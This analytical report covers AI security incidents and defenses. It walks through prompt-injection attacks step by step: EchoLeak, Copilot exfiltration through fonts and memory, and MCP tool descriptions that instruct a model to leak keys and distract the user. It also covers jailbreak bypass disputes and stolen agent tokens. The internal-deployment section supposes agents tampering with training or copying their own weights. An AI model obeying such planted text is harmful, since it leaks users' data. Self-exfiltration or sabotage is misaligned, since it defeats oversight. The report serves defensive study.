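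The last control is *revocation*, in which the developer cancels a key or closes an account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems and investigators found them. This count excludes undetected accounts, so it doesn't measure the share of misuse the company catches.

Banned users also come back. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool of accounts. Canceling a stolen key stops the rightful owner's software from working too.

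### How well the protections hold

The best independent measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. It reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found ways around the protections of every system it tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Results also differ between companies, so newer models aren't necessarily harder to misuse.

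According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's protections before its launch. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a broad range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and it doubts that any developer can currently prevent every narrower bypass.

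A single narrower bypass prompted the government's order of June 12. Anthropic objected that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company nevertheless trained an improved classifier to block the behavior. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

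Anthropic's objection was reasonable, although the company had an obvious commercial interest in calling the bypass minor. If any bypass justified a recall, the UK institute's results would justify recalling every system it had tested. The two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a bypass is. Bove reports that Anthropic has since said it will work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity score.

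Attackers' choice of models provides further evidence. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills by training on its answers, but gave up after the protections spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos in the period it reviewed, though it could count only what it detected. The hacktivist, the Russian spies and the other cyber attackers in its report all used its less protected models.

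## Prompt injection against deployed assistants

Account checks do little against prompt injection because the attacker doesn't have to log in. The attacker plants text, perhaps in an email or a shared document, and another person's assistant reads it and acts on it with that person's permissions.

### How planted text becomes a command

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email. The application puts the messages into the same sequence of tokens as its developer's instructions and the employee's request. One message contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The model learned in training to follow instructions in its prompt and cannot reliably identify this one as coming from a stranger, so it may produce a command for the email tool. If it does, the application runs the command because it came from the model, and does so through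 the employee's account, so the mail server accepts it.

Developers can put labels around outside text, but the labels are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them. Planted text can also arrive by less obvious routes, such as the description of a tool the assistant connects to.

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the computer's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. It had permission to change that file even though the user didn't, and it never checked whose authority it was using.

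An email assistant is a deputy of this kind, because it holds the employee's permissions while reading text from strangers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C points out that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable."

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by whom the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, usually to get harmful information. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, usually to steal the user's data or misuse the user's tools. The two attacks can be worded similarly, but a developer can ban a jailbreaker, whereas the account involved in a prompt injection belongs to the victim.

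Data theft by prompt injection requires three conditions, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta." The assistant must have access to private data, read untrusted content, and have some way to send data out. An email assistant usually meets all three.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an assistant that can spend money may do harm without leaking anything. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a Morse code message on X that led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, from a wallet.

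### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a way to steal a company's data by sending it one email. Their target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and other Office programs. The flaw became known as EchoLeak, with the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the message reads like an ordinary request to a human colleague and gets through.
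2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material, and the attacker's email ends up in the prompt beside confidential documents.
3. Copilot follows the email and writes confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The address is supposedly that of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it automatically. The request carries the details out, and the employee doesn't have to click on anything.
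5. The program loads images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, will fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker routes the image through it.

The email also tells Copilot not to mention it, so the employee sees a broken image at most.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate what was only a demonstration when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak is still valuable evidence because it defeated three successive defenses in a product that thousands of businesses used.

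### The same assistant in 2026

Five months after the EchoLeak fix, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported another way to get data out of Copilot. Microsoft finished fixing this flaw, CVE-2026-24299, on March 5, 2026, and Rehberger explained it in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

In one demonstration by Rehberger, a user opens a shared Word document and types "hi there" to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document lead Copilot to search the user's mailbox for a particular email and then create a small web page. Copilot stripped images from such pages but allowed fonts from outside servers, so the page requests a font from the attacker's server at an address containing the text of the email. By default, Copilot displayed only the page's code, which would not have loaded the font, so Rehberger added a request to show the preview.

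Rehberger also found a way to make the attack last by using Copilot's memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. He hid an instruction in a biography of Albert Einstein. When a user asked for a summary of the biography, Copilot ended it by asking whether the information was helpful, and either answer caused it to save a new "memory." From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into Copilot, the attacker received it. Microsoft reported fixing the memory flaw in December 2025. But according to its documentation as of April 2026, changes to memory left no entries in the audit log, so a company could not use the log to find which employees' assistants had been altered.

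Other researchers soon found more leaks, even as earlier ones were patched. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw, made public in June, that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes with a specially written link. Microsoft patched another link-based leak in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

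Criminals are also trying prompt injection. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to more than 90 percent. Much of the difference comes from how hard the testers tried.

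A *static* test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while in an *adaptive* test the attacker studies the defense and revises the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive tests on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In their automated attacks, a program proposes several wordings, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best wordings to write the next batch. The team also held a competition with more than 500 people.

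The attack success rate originally reported for most of the 12 defenses was near zero. The adaptive attacks raised it above 90 percent for most of them. One defense repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of its real task. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step required before the assistant could do what the user wanted. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, from 2 percent to 96 percent.

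These rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when it attacked filters, it let the attacking program see the filter's confidence score after each try, which a criminal emailing a stranger's assistant could not see. But the human participants, who had only limited feedback, collectively beat every defense on a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

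More recent tests cover commercial models. Anthropic publishes results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported those for Opus 5, including results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *FrontierBreach*, a late 2026 benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an open invitation to extract a secret file from an assistant by email.

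| Source | Model | Setting and attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added protections |
| Irarrázaval | Claude Opus 4.6 | Email, more than 6,000 messages | 0% |
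| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| He and Zharmagambetov | 13 models | Tools, coding and computer use, rate over all attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks, listed as "k=5," which normally means five tries | 2.4%, 7.6%, 10.0% |

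The first four rows all concern the same model, so a success rate means little without the setting. Irarrázaval's result is encouraging because more than 2,000 people took part and the assistant had only a short, basic security prompt. But the conditions favored the defender. The assistant was told not to reply to emails, so attackers learned nothing from their failures. By about the 500th email, it had written in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. A real attack would more likely be one message among a hundred ordinary ones.

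The number of attempts matters because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 17.8 percent for one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200, but if attempts were independent, it would have passed 99 percent after 25. Some scenarios must have resisted nearly every attempt. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with the earlier Opus 4.5, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, which is a better guide to risk than a single attempt.

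Measured success rates also depend on the quality of the attacks. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 2.8 percent of cases after 15 attempts, while PromptArmor reports 10 percent for the later Fable 5.2. The model is unlikely to have got worse, since *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the version in between, reports better resistance to this kind of attack. PromptArmor's tasks are longer and its attacks newer. As a security vendor, PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to look for high rates.

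A newer model isn't always safer. In PromptArmor's tests, OpenAI's rate improved from 33.3 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra, but Moonshot's worsened from 31.4 percent with Kimi K3 to 50.0 percent with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company should therefore retest its assistant after updating the model.

### Lowering the rate and limiting the damage

Training and filtering make planted text less likely to work. They are convenient because the assistant keeps all its abilities and the customer has little to configure. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but many successful injections look like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch those would also block many real ones.

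The other approach assumes that some attacks will succeed and limits what a hijacked assistant can do. David C recommends enforcing these limits with ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in planted text. Designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do.

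Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more elaborate design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a security policy.

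A planted sentence in the notes can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes. It could still make the second model extract the wrong address. The policy has to guard against that, for example by allowing the document to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and it typically used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write the policies. The design suits tasks the assistant can plan in advance, but it handles a request such as "do whatever this email asks" badly, because the plan depends on the untrusted text. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a planted sentence from making a summary false.

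Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is much easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. The last property is broader than the trifecta's "way to send data out," so the rule also covers an agent that can spend money.

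This restriction makes assistants less autonomous. An assistant that reads both strangers' messages and private files could draft a reply but would need a person's approval to send it. Approval takes time, and a person who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them carefully. An agent with only two of the properties can also still cause some harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' posts and publishes its own could spread spam without access to private data.

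The rule also works only if the designer finds every way data can leave the system. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a designer who counted only its official tools might have concluded that it had only two of the three properties. EchoLeak sent data out through an image that loaded automatically.

Rehberger argues that Microsoft can realistically control only one of the three conditions, the route by which data leaves, because Copilot has to read people's mail and files to be useful. Google and OpenAI restrict the web addresses that their assistants open automatically, favoring ones already in a public search index, which won't include an address that contains a stolen password. Rehberger notes that attackers can still leak small amounts of data despite these restrictions. Reddy and Gujral would also keep outside email out of any prompt that contains internal documents, though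 some answers would then miss relevant messages.

### Whether anyone can remove the problem

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with *parameterized queries*, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model doesn't separate commands from data, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that organizations should not use language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection caused years of breaches before safer methods became standard, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their applications.

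According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. ekr (2026) wrote in a July working draft on AI security policy that nobody knows how to secure agentic systems completely.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is much more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing, and The Decoder suggests that the browser problem may be solved. Irarrázaval also became less worried about prompt injection. But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios only rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate above about 2.3 percent. Even that limit assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and attackers look for ones that don't.

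CaMeL is a better reply, because it restores the separation between commands and data outside the model. It takes commands from the user's request and treats everything else as data, much as in a parameterized query. David C cites this work with approval, so there is less disagreement here than there seems to be. The model can still mistake data for commands, but a company can build a system around it that limits the damage. Nobody has an equivalent solution for an assistant that has to act freely on whatever it reads.

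### Why protecting the weights doesn't help

A prompt injection changes the text that a model reads but leaves its weights unchanged. Even the false memories in Rehberger's demonstration were stored text, which the user could delete. Protecting Copilot's weights at SL5 would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the stolen data was in employees' mail and files. However, a hijacked coding agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the weights.

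An attacker can prepare a prompt injection without a copy of the weights. Some automated methods use the weights to calculate which changes to the wording bring the model closer to the desired answer, but Nasr and colleagues found these methods unreliable. They generally recommend attacks that work with text alone, which anyone can try against an ordinary API. Attack strategies found by He and Zharmagambetov worked across several families of models, so an attacker can also practice on a public model and then use the result against a closed one.

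Open and closed models are therefore vulnerable for the same reason, though not always to the same degree. All 22 models in PromptArmor's benchmark failed some tests. Closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest failure rates, while the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro failed half the tests. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also closed, failed a third, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference, and training is a likelier cause.

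One practical advantage of a hosted service is that its operator can repair it for everyone at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without its customers having to do anything, while people who run a downloaded model have to update their own software. Microsoft would have had this advantage even if Copilot's weights had been public, because it comes from running the service.

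## Compromised connections between agents and other systems

An agent's permissions usually depend on a stored credential. An attacker who copies that credential can use the permissions directly, without planting a message for the agent to read.

### How an agent gets standing authority

An *integration* is a connection that gives an agent standing permission to use another system. Suppose a sales manager wants the chatbot on her company's website to record new leads in Salesforce, an online service for customer records. She logs in to Salesforce once and approves the connection. Salesforce then gives the chatbot's maker a *token*, a string of characters that works like a password with limited rights. (It is unrelated to the word fragments, also called tokens, that a model processes.) Most large services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets the manager grant access without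 sharing her password.

An OAuth *access token* usually expires soon, but the chatbot's maker often also holds a *refresh token*, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so the connection can keep working long after she has forgotten about it.

Software companies offer such links ready-made, as *connectors* or *plugins*. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and donated to a foundation a year later. An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools, such as "send an email," to any compatible application. The application adds the server's description of each tool to the model's prompt so that the model can determine when and how to use it. The server may need its own credentials, which an employee might keep in a configuration file on a laptop. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, says that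 almost every company now has an MCP server and that employees install them daily (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*).

An attacker can compromise a connection between an agent and another system by obtaining the credential, or the authority behind it, without having to deceive the model. The connected tool can also carry hostile instructions, which the model follows using its own legitimate permissions. These problems need separate defenses, because training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't protect against a stolen token, and replacing the token doesn't stop the agent from obeying a malicious tool.

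### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft that talks to visitors on its customers' websites. In August 2025, an attacker used Drift's stored tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that had connected the two.

The attacker had been inside Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, since March. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the attacker downloaded code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole the tokens for customers' integrations. By early September, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst says that one token stolen from Salesloft was enough to reach the tokens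 of any organization linked to Drift.

From at least August 8 to August 18, the attacker used the tokens to export customer accounts, user lists and support cases from Salesforce. Google's investigators concluded that the attacker mainly wanted to find more credentials (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and Snowflake, a data storage service. The attacker also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

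Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, but by early September The Hacker News (2025) had counted only 22 that confirmed they were affected. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 excludes any affected organizations that had not disclosed it or were still investigating.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of its losses. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 with the stolen credential and spent parts of the next few days counting records and checking how many requests the system would allow. On August 17, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft canceled the connections on August 20, but nobody told Cloudflare that the breach affected it until August 23,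 six days after the theft.

Cloudflare's staff then searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests while troubleshooting, so the stolen connection had exposed credentials belonging to people who may never have heard of Drift. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

The attackers did not need to trick Drift's model, and the theft would have worked just as well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form. A security executive at AppOmni told CyberScoop that companies had long overlooked the risk from OAuth tokens. The breach therefore mainly illustrates the risk of hundreds of companies giving one supplier standing access, and is only weak evidence that AI creates a new kind of flaw. Agents do, however, give companies more reasons to grant such access.

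A bug in a connector can also let an attacker use an integration's authority without stealing a token. In November 2026, Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. One of them, in a server from Amazon Web Services, let the researchers bypass certain authentication checks and carry out unauthorized operations in a test account. Amazon published a bulletin on October 27 advising users to upgrade. Many of the other flaws, which the firm had reported privately, still had no fix. Attackers could automate the search for such flaws, as the researchers did. Matthews reports that an AI tool sped up the search after an initial period of human work, and one researcher said that it took three days.

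### A tool that carries its own instructions

*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, shows how a malicious tool could use its description to attack an agent. The example tool supposedly adds two numbers, but it also accepts a third input, labeled as a side note. Its description instructs the model to read two files on the user's computer and put their contents in the side note, claiming that the tool will not work otherwise. One file holds settings and credentials for other MCP servers, and the other is a private key for logging in to remote machines. The description also tells the model to distract the user with an explanation of how addition works.

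Invariant Labs connected this tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent them to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but this gave little protection because the dialog didn't show the full input and the user couldn't see the key.

This is a form of prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a particular email or document, because the application automatically loads the description the model needs to use the tool. The attack can also lead to the other kind of failure, since an attacker who receives the credentials in the settings file no longer needs the agent.

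In another experiment, Cursor had a trusted email tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers, which came from a different server. According to the malicious tool's description, all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The address was the attacker's. Cursor then sent the user's email there even when the user had named another recipient. It never had to run the malicious tool. Willison connects such attacks to the confused deputy problem.

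A tool's server can change the tool's description after installation, so checking it beforehand isn't enough. Invariant Labs recommends that applications show users the full description and *pin* it, which means computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of the approved text and refusing to proceed if the hash changes. Pinning blocks malicious changes made after approval, but it doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents a scanner that checks for both problems.

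These experiments involved no real victims, and they show that the attack can work but not how often it would succeed. They used models from early 2025, and newer models generally resist planted instructions better. Invariant Labs sold security products for agents, so it had an interest in alarming people, but it published enough of its method for others to repeat the test.

Invariant Labs and Hen differ on whether MCP itself is at fault, but they are discussing different flaws. Hen mainly blames the developers who implement MCP, and she is talking about bugs such as Amazon's, which a programmer can fix without changing the standard. Invariant Labs calls the trust in tool descriptions a fundamental flaw that needs changes to the protocol, the servers and the applications. Its attack works even if every program follows the standard correctly, because a model has to read a tool's description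 to use the tool.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a months-old security startup, attacked Anthropic and got into some of its internal systems. They got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT, so the case concerns a developer's own office systems rather than an agent in a product it sells. As with the contractor's login to Mythos Preview, outsiders got in through a supplier.

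Cathedral worked under an Anthropic program that invites researchers to look for flaws. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays the Washington Post's reporting on a draft of Cathedral's findings. The agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

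Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems, including business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had broken the program's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that nobody has independently settled the dispute, and that neither company has named the vendors or the flaws.

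Some of the facts favor Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours cover only the part that worked. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that the company had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. Cathedral also has a commercial interest in a dramatic result because it sells cybersecurity tools.

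But Anthropic had a reason to play the matter down, since it was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The phrase "some of the activity" also implies that Anthropic's monitoring missed the rest. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation, gave the most useful opinion. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he considered the problem significant and common to all companies that connect outside applications to their systems, but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

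If Anthropic's account is right, outsiders got into its office systems but did not get past the protection on its model weights. This could happen even at a company with a high security level. RAND's SL3 rule for suppliers covers only those who could reach sensitive material, and a company might decide that the maker of its recruiting software could not. Salary records don't help anyone copy a model, but internal messages about unreleased models might, so a strict assessor would have to check which systems the sales and HR software could reach.

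### Who can apply the controls

Most controls for integrations are ordinary, but no single company can apply them all. The connector's maker, such as Salesloft, stores the tokens, while the customer decides what to connect. The model's developer may have no part in the connection unless it also makes the application or the connector.

| Control | Model's developer | Connector's maker | Customer |
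|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Sets defaults in its own applications | Chooses how much access to request | Chooses how much to grant |
| Short-lived credentials | Can expire its own API keys | Stores and renews tokens for integrations | Replaces the keys it manages |
| An identity for each agent | Can support this in its own applications | Can make its product log in under a separate account | Creates the account and watches its activity |
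| Inventory of connections | Sees only those that run through its service | Knows which customers it serves | Can list everything its staff have connected |
| Revocation | Can cut off access to the model | Cancels the tokens it manages | Cancels its own keys and disables accounts |

Narrow permissions limited the damage in part of the Drift breach. The email tokens gave access only to Google accounts specifically connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. Cloudflare's Salesforce connection was much broader. It could be used to export years of support cases, which a chatbot that passes on visitors' questions presumably has little need to do.

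A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but only if the thief can't renew it. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its integrations every week. The attacker stole the data less than five days after first logging in to Cloudflare's account, so even a weekly change might have come too late. A thief who is still inside the connector maker's systems can also take the new secret. Cloudflare also recommends accepting a credential only from expected network addresses. This rule would have blocked the logins in the Drift campaign that came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

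Giving each agent its own identity lets a company trace the agent's actions and disable it without locking out anyone else. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log shows only the employee's name, and disabling the account locks out both. Drift had a separate user account in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, so Cloudflare could disable that account without locking out its staff. Google told affected companies to search their logs for unusual activity by the Drift user. A company with three agents should give each its own identity for the same reasons.

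A company needs an inventory of its connections because it can't cancel one it doesn't know about. After the breach, Larsen and colleagues urged Drift's customers to review every outside service they had connected to it. Such a review is harder with MCP, because any employee can install a server without asking the IT department.

Salesloft and Salesforce finally stopped the Drift attacks on August 20 by revoking the tokens. Salesloft could revoke only the OAuth tokens it managed. Customers who had connected other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, CyberScoop reported. Revoking tokens could not recover the stolen data, so customers also had to find and replace any passwords in it.

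Cloudflare accepted its part of the blame, writing that when a tool it has chosen is compromised, "we own the consequences." That is admirable, but a customer can't inspect its supplier's cloud account, and Cloudflare learned of the breach only when its suppliers told it. Each party should be responsible for what it can control. Salesloft could protect the tokens, and Cloudflare could limit what they gave access to. Amazon could fix its MCP server, but anyone running the old version had to install the update.

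The model's developer is responsible for hardly any of this work. In the Drift case, even if the developer had met SL5, every token would still have been in Salesloft's cloud account. Two companies can use the same model, one for an agent that reads a single calendar and the other for an agent that holds a permanent key to all the company's customer records. The developer's security level is the same for both, so neither company can use it to judge how safe its deployment is.

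A developer could make a narrower promise about the parts it controls. If it makes the assistant as well as the model, it can pin tool descriptions, show users exactly what a tool will receive, and review the connectors in its own directory. An assessor could check these measures, but would still have to visit the customer to find out which credentials the agent holds and whether anyone remembers granting them.

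## Misuse of models inside the companies that build them

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and automated systems, often before release. AI companies usually give these models more access than an outside customer would. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. These agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

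### Why internal use carries different risks

Staff usually get the strongest models first. IAPS notes in its guide to internal risk reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, compared with Anthropic's six weeks with Mythos Preview. Few outsiders can test a model during this period, and some models are never released.

Staff may also use a *helpful-only* model, a version without the usual refusals and filters. Companies make these because testers need to know what a model can do without these safeguards. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much it helped people with virology protocols. The same version would be just as helpful to an employee who wanted to make a weapon.

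Internal models often have access to large amounts of computing power and to the company's source code, training systems, safety tests and security controls. A customer's agent can damage that customer's business, but an internal agent that can edit training code could affect the next model and, through it, every customer.

Automating research will probably make this worse. IAPS expects companies to become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit from them. The most capable systems would then be visible only to the people who built them.

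### An employee, an intruder or an agent

An employee can misuse a model that the company has given them permission to use. An intruder can break in and run the model on the company's own computers, sending out only the answers. This lets the intruder use the weights without removing them or buying chips. A spy might prefer this access to a stolen copy, which never improves, though the company can cut off the access as soon as it notices. An agent can also do something harmful that nobody asked for.

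IAPS divides the harms that employees and agents could cause into sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse, and exfiltration, which means copying the weights without authorization. The table adds intruders and gives an example of each combination of actor and harm.

| | Sabotage | Misuse | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Rigs a safety test so that a dangerous model passes | Plans a cyberattack with a helpful-only model | Copies the weights for a foreign government |
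| Intruder | Plants bad examples in the training data | Does weapons research on the company's computers | Steals the weights |
| Agent | Tampers with the training of the next model | Attacks another company without instructions | Copies its own weights to an outside server |

A weight security level grades protection against only the last column.

IAPS mostly sets outside intruders aside, on the grounds that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one. That is a fair reason to leave out theft, but it doesn't cover an intruder who uses the model in place. A public account would not give that person an unreleased model, and certainly not one without refusals. (An outsider might also take over one of the company's coding agents, which is a separate route.)

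IAPS judges whether internal use is safe by asking about means, motive and opportunity. For an employee, the means include whatever help the internal model gives beyond what public models give. If a public model would help an attacker just as much, internal deployment adds little danger. IAPS considers safety arguments based on a lack of means the most likely to stop holding, since models keep improving. Arguments based on a lack of opportunity depend on access controls and monitoring, so the company has to keep attacking its own controls to check that they still work.

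### How soon protection should follow

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has argued in an online discussion that a company whose AI makes research ten times faster needs SL5 protection against theft. He thinks that soon afterward it needs equally strong protection for its research secrets and against unauthorized internal use. His example of such use is a foreign adversary using the company's model and computers for weapons research.

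It makes sense to put theft protection first because a company can remove an intruder from its systems but can't get back stolen weights. Preventing internal misuse may well take longer, though, because hardly anyone needs to copy the weights, while the company wants much of its staff to use the model every day. A company that finished its theft protection before starting on internal misuse would probably have those safeguards in place too late.

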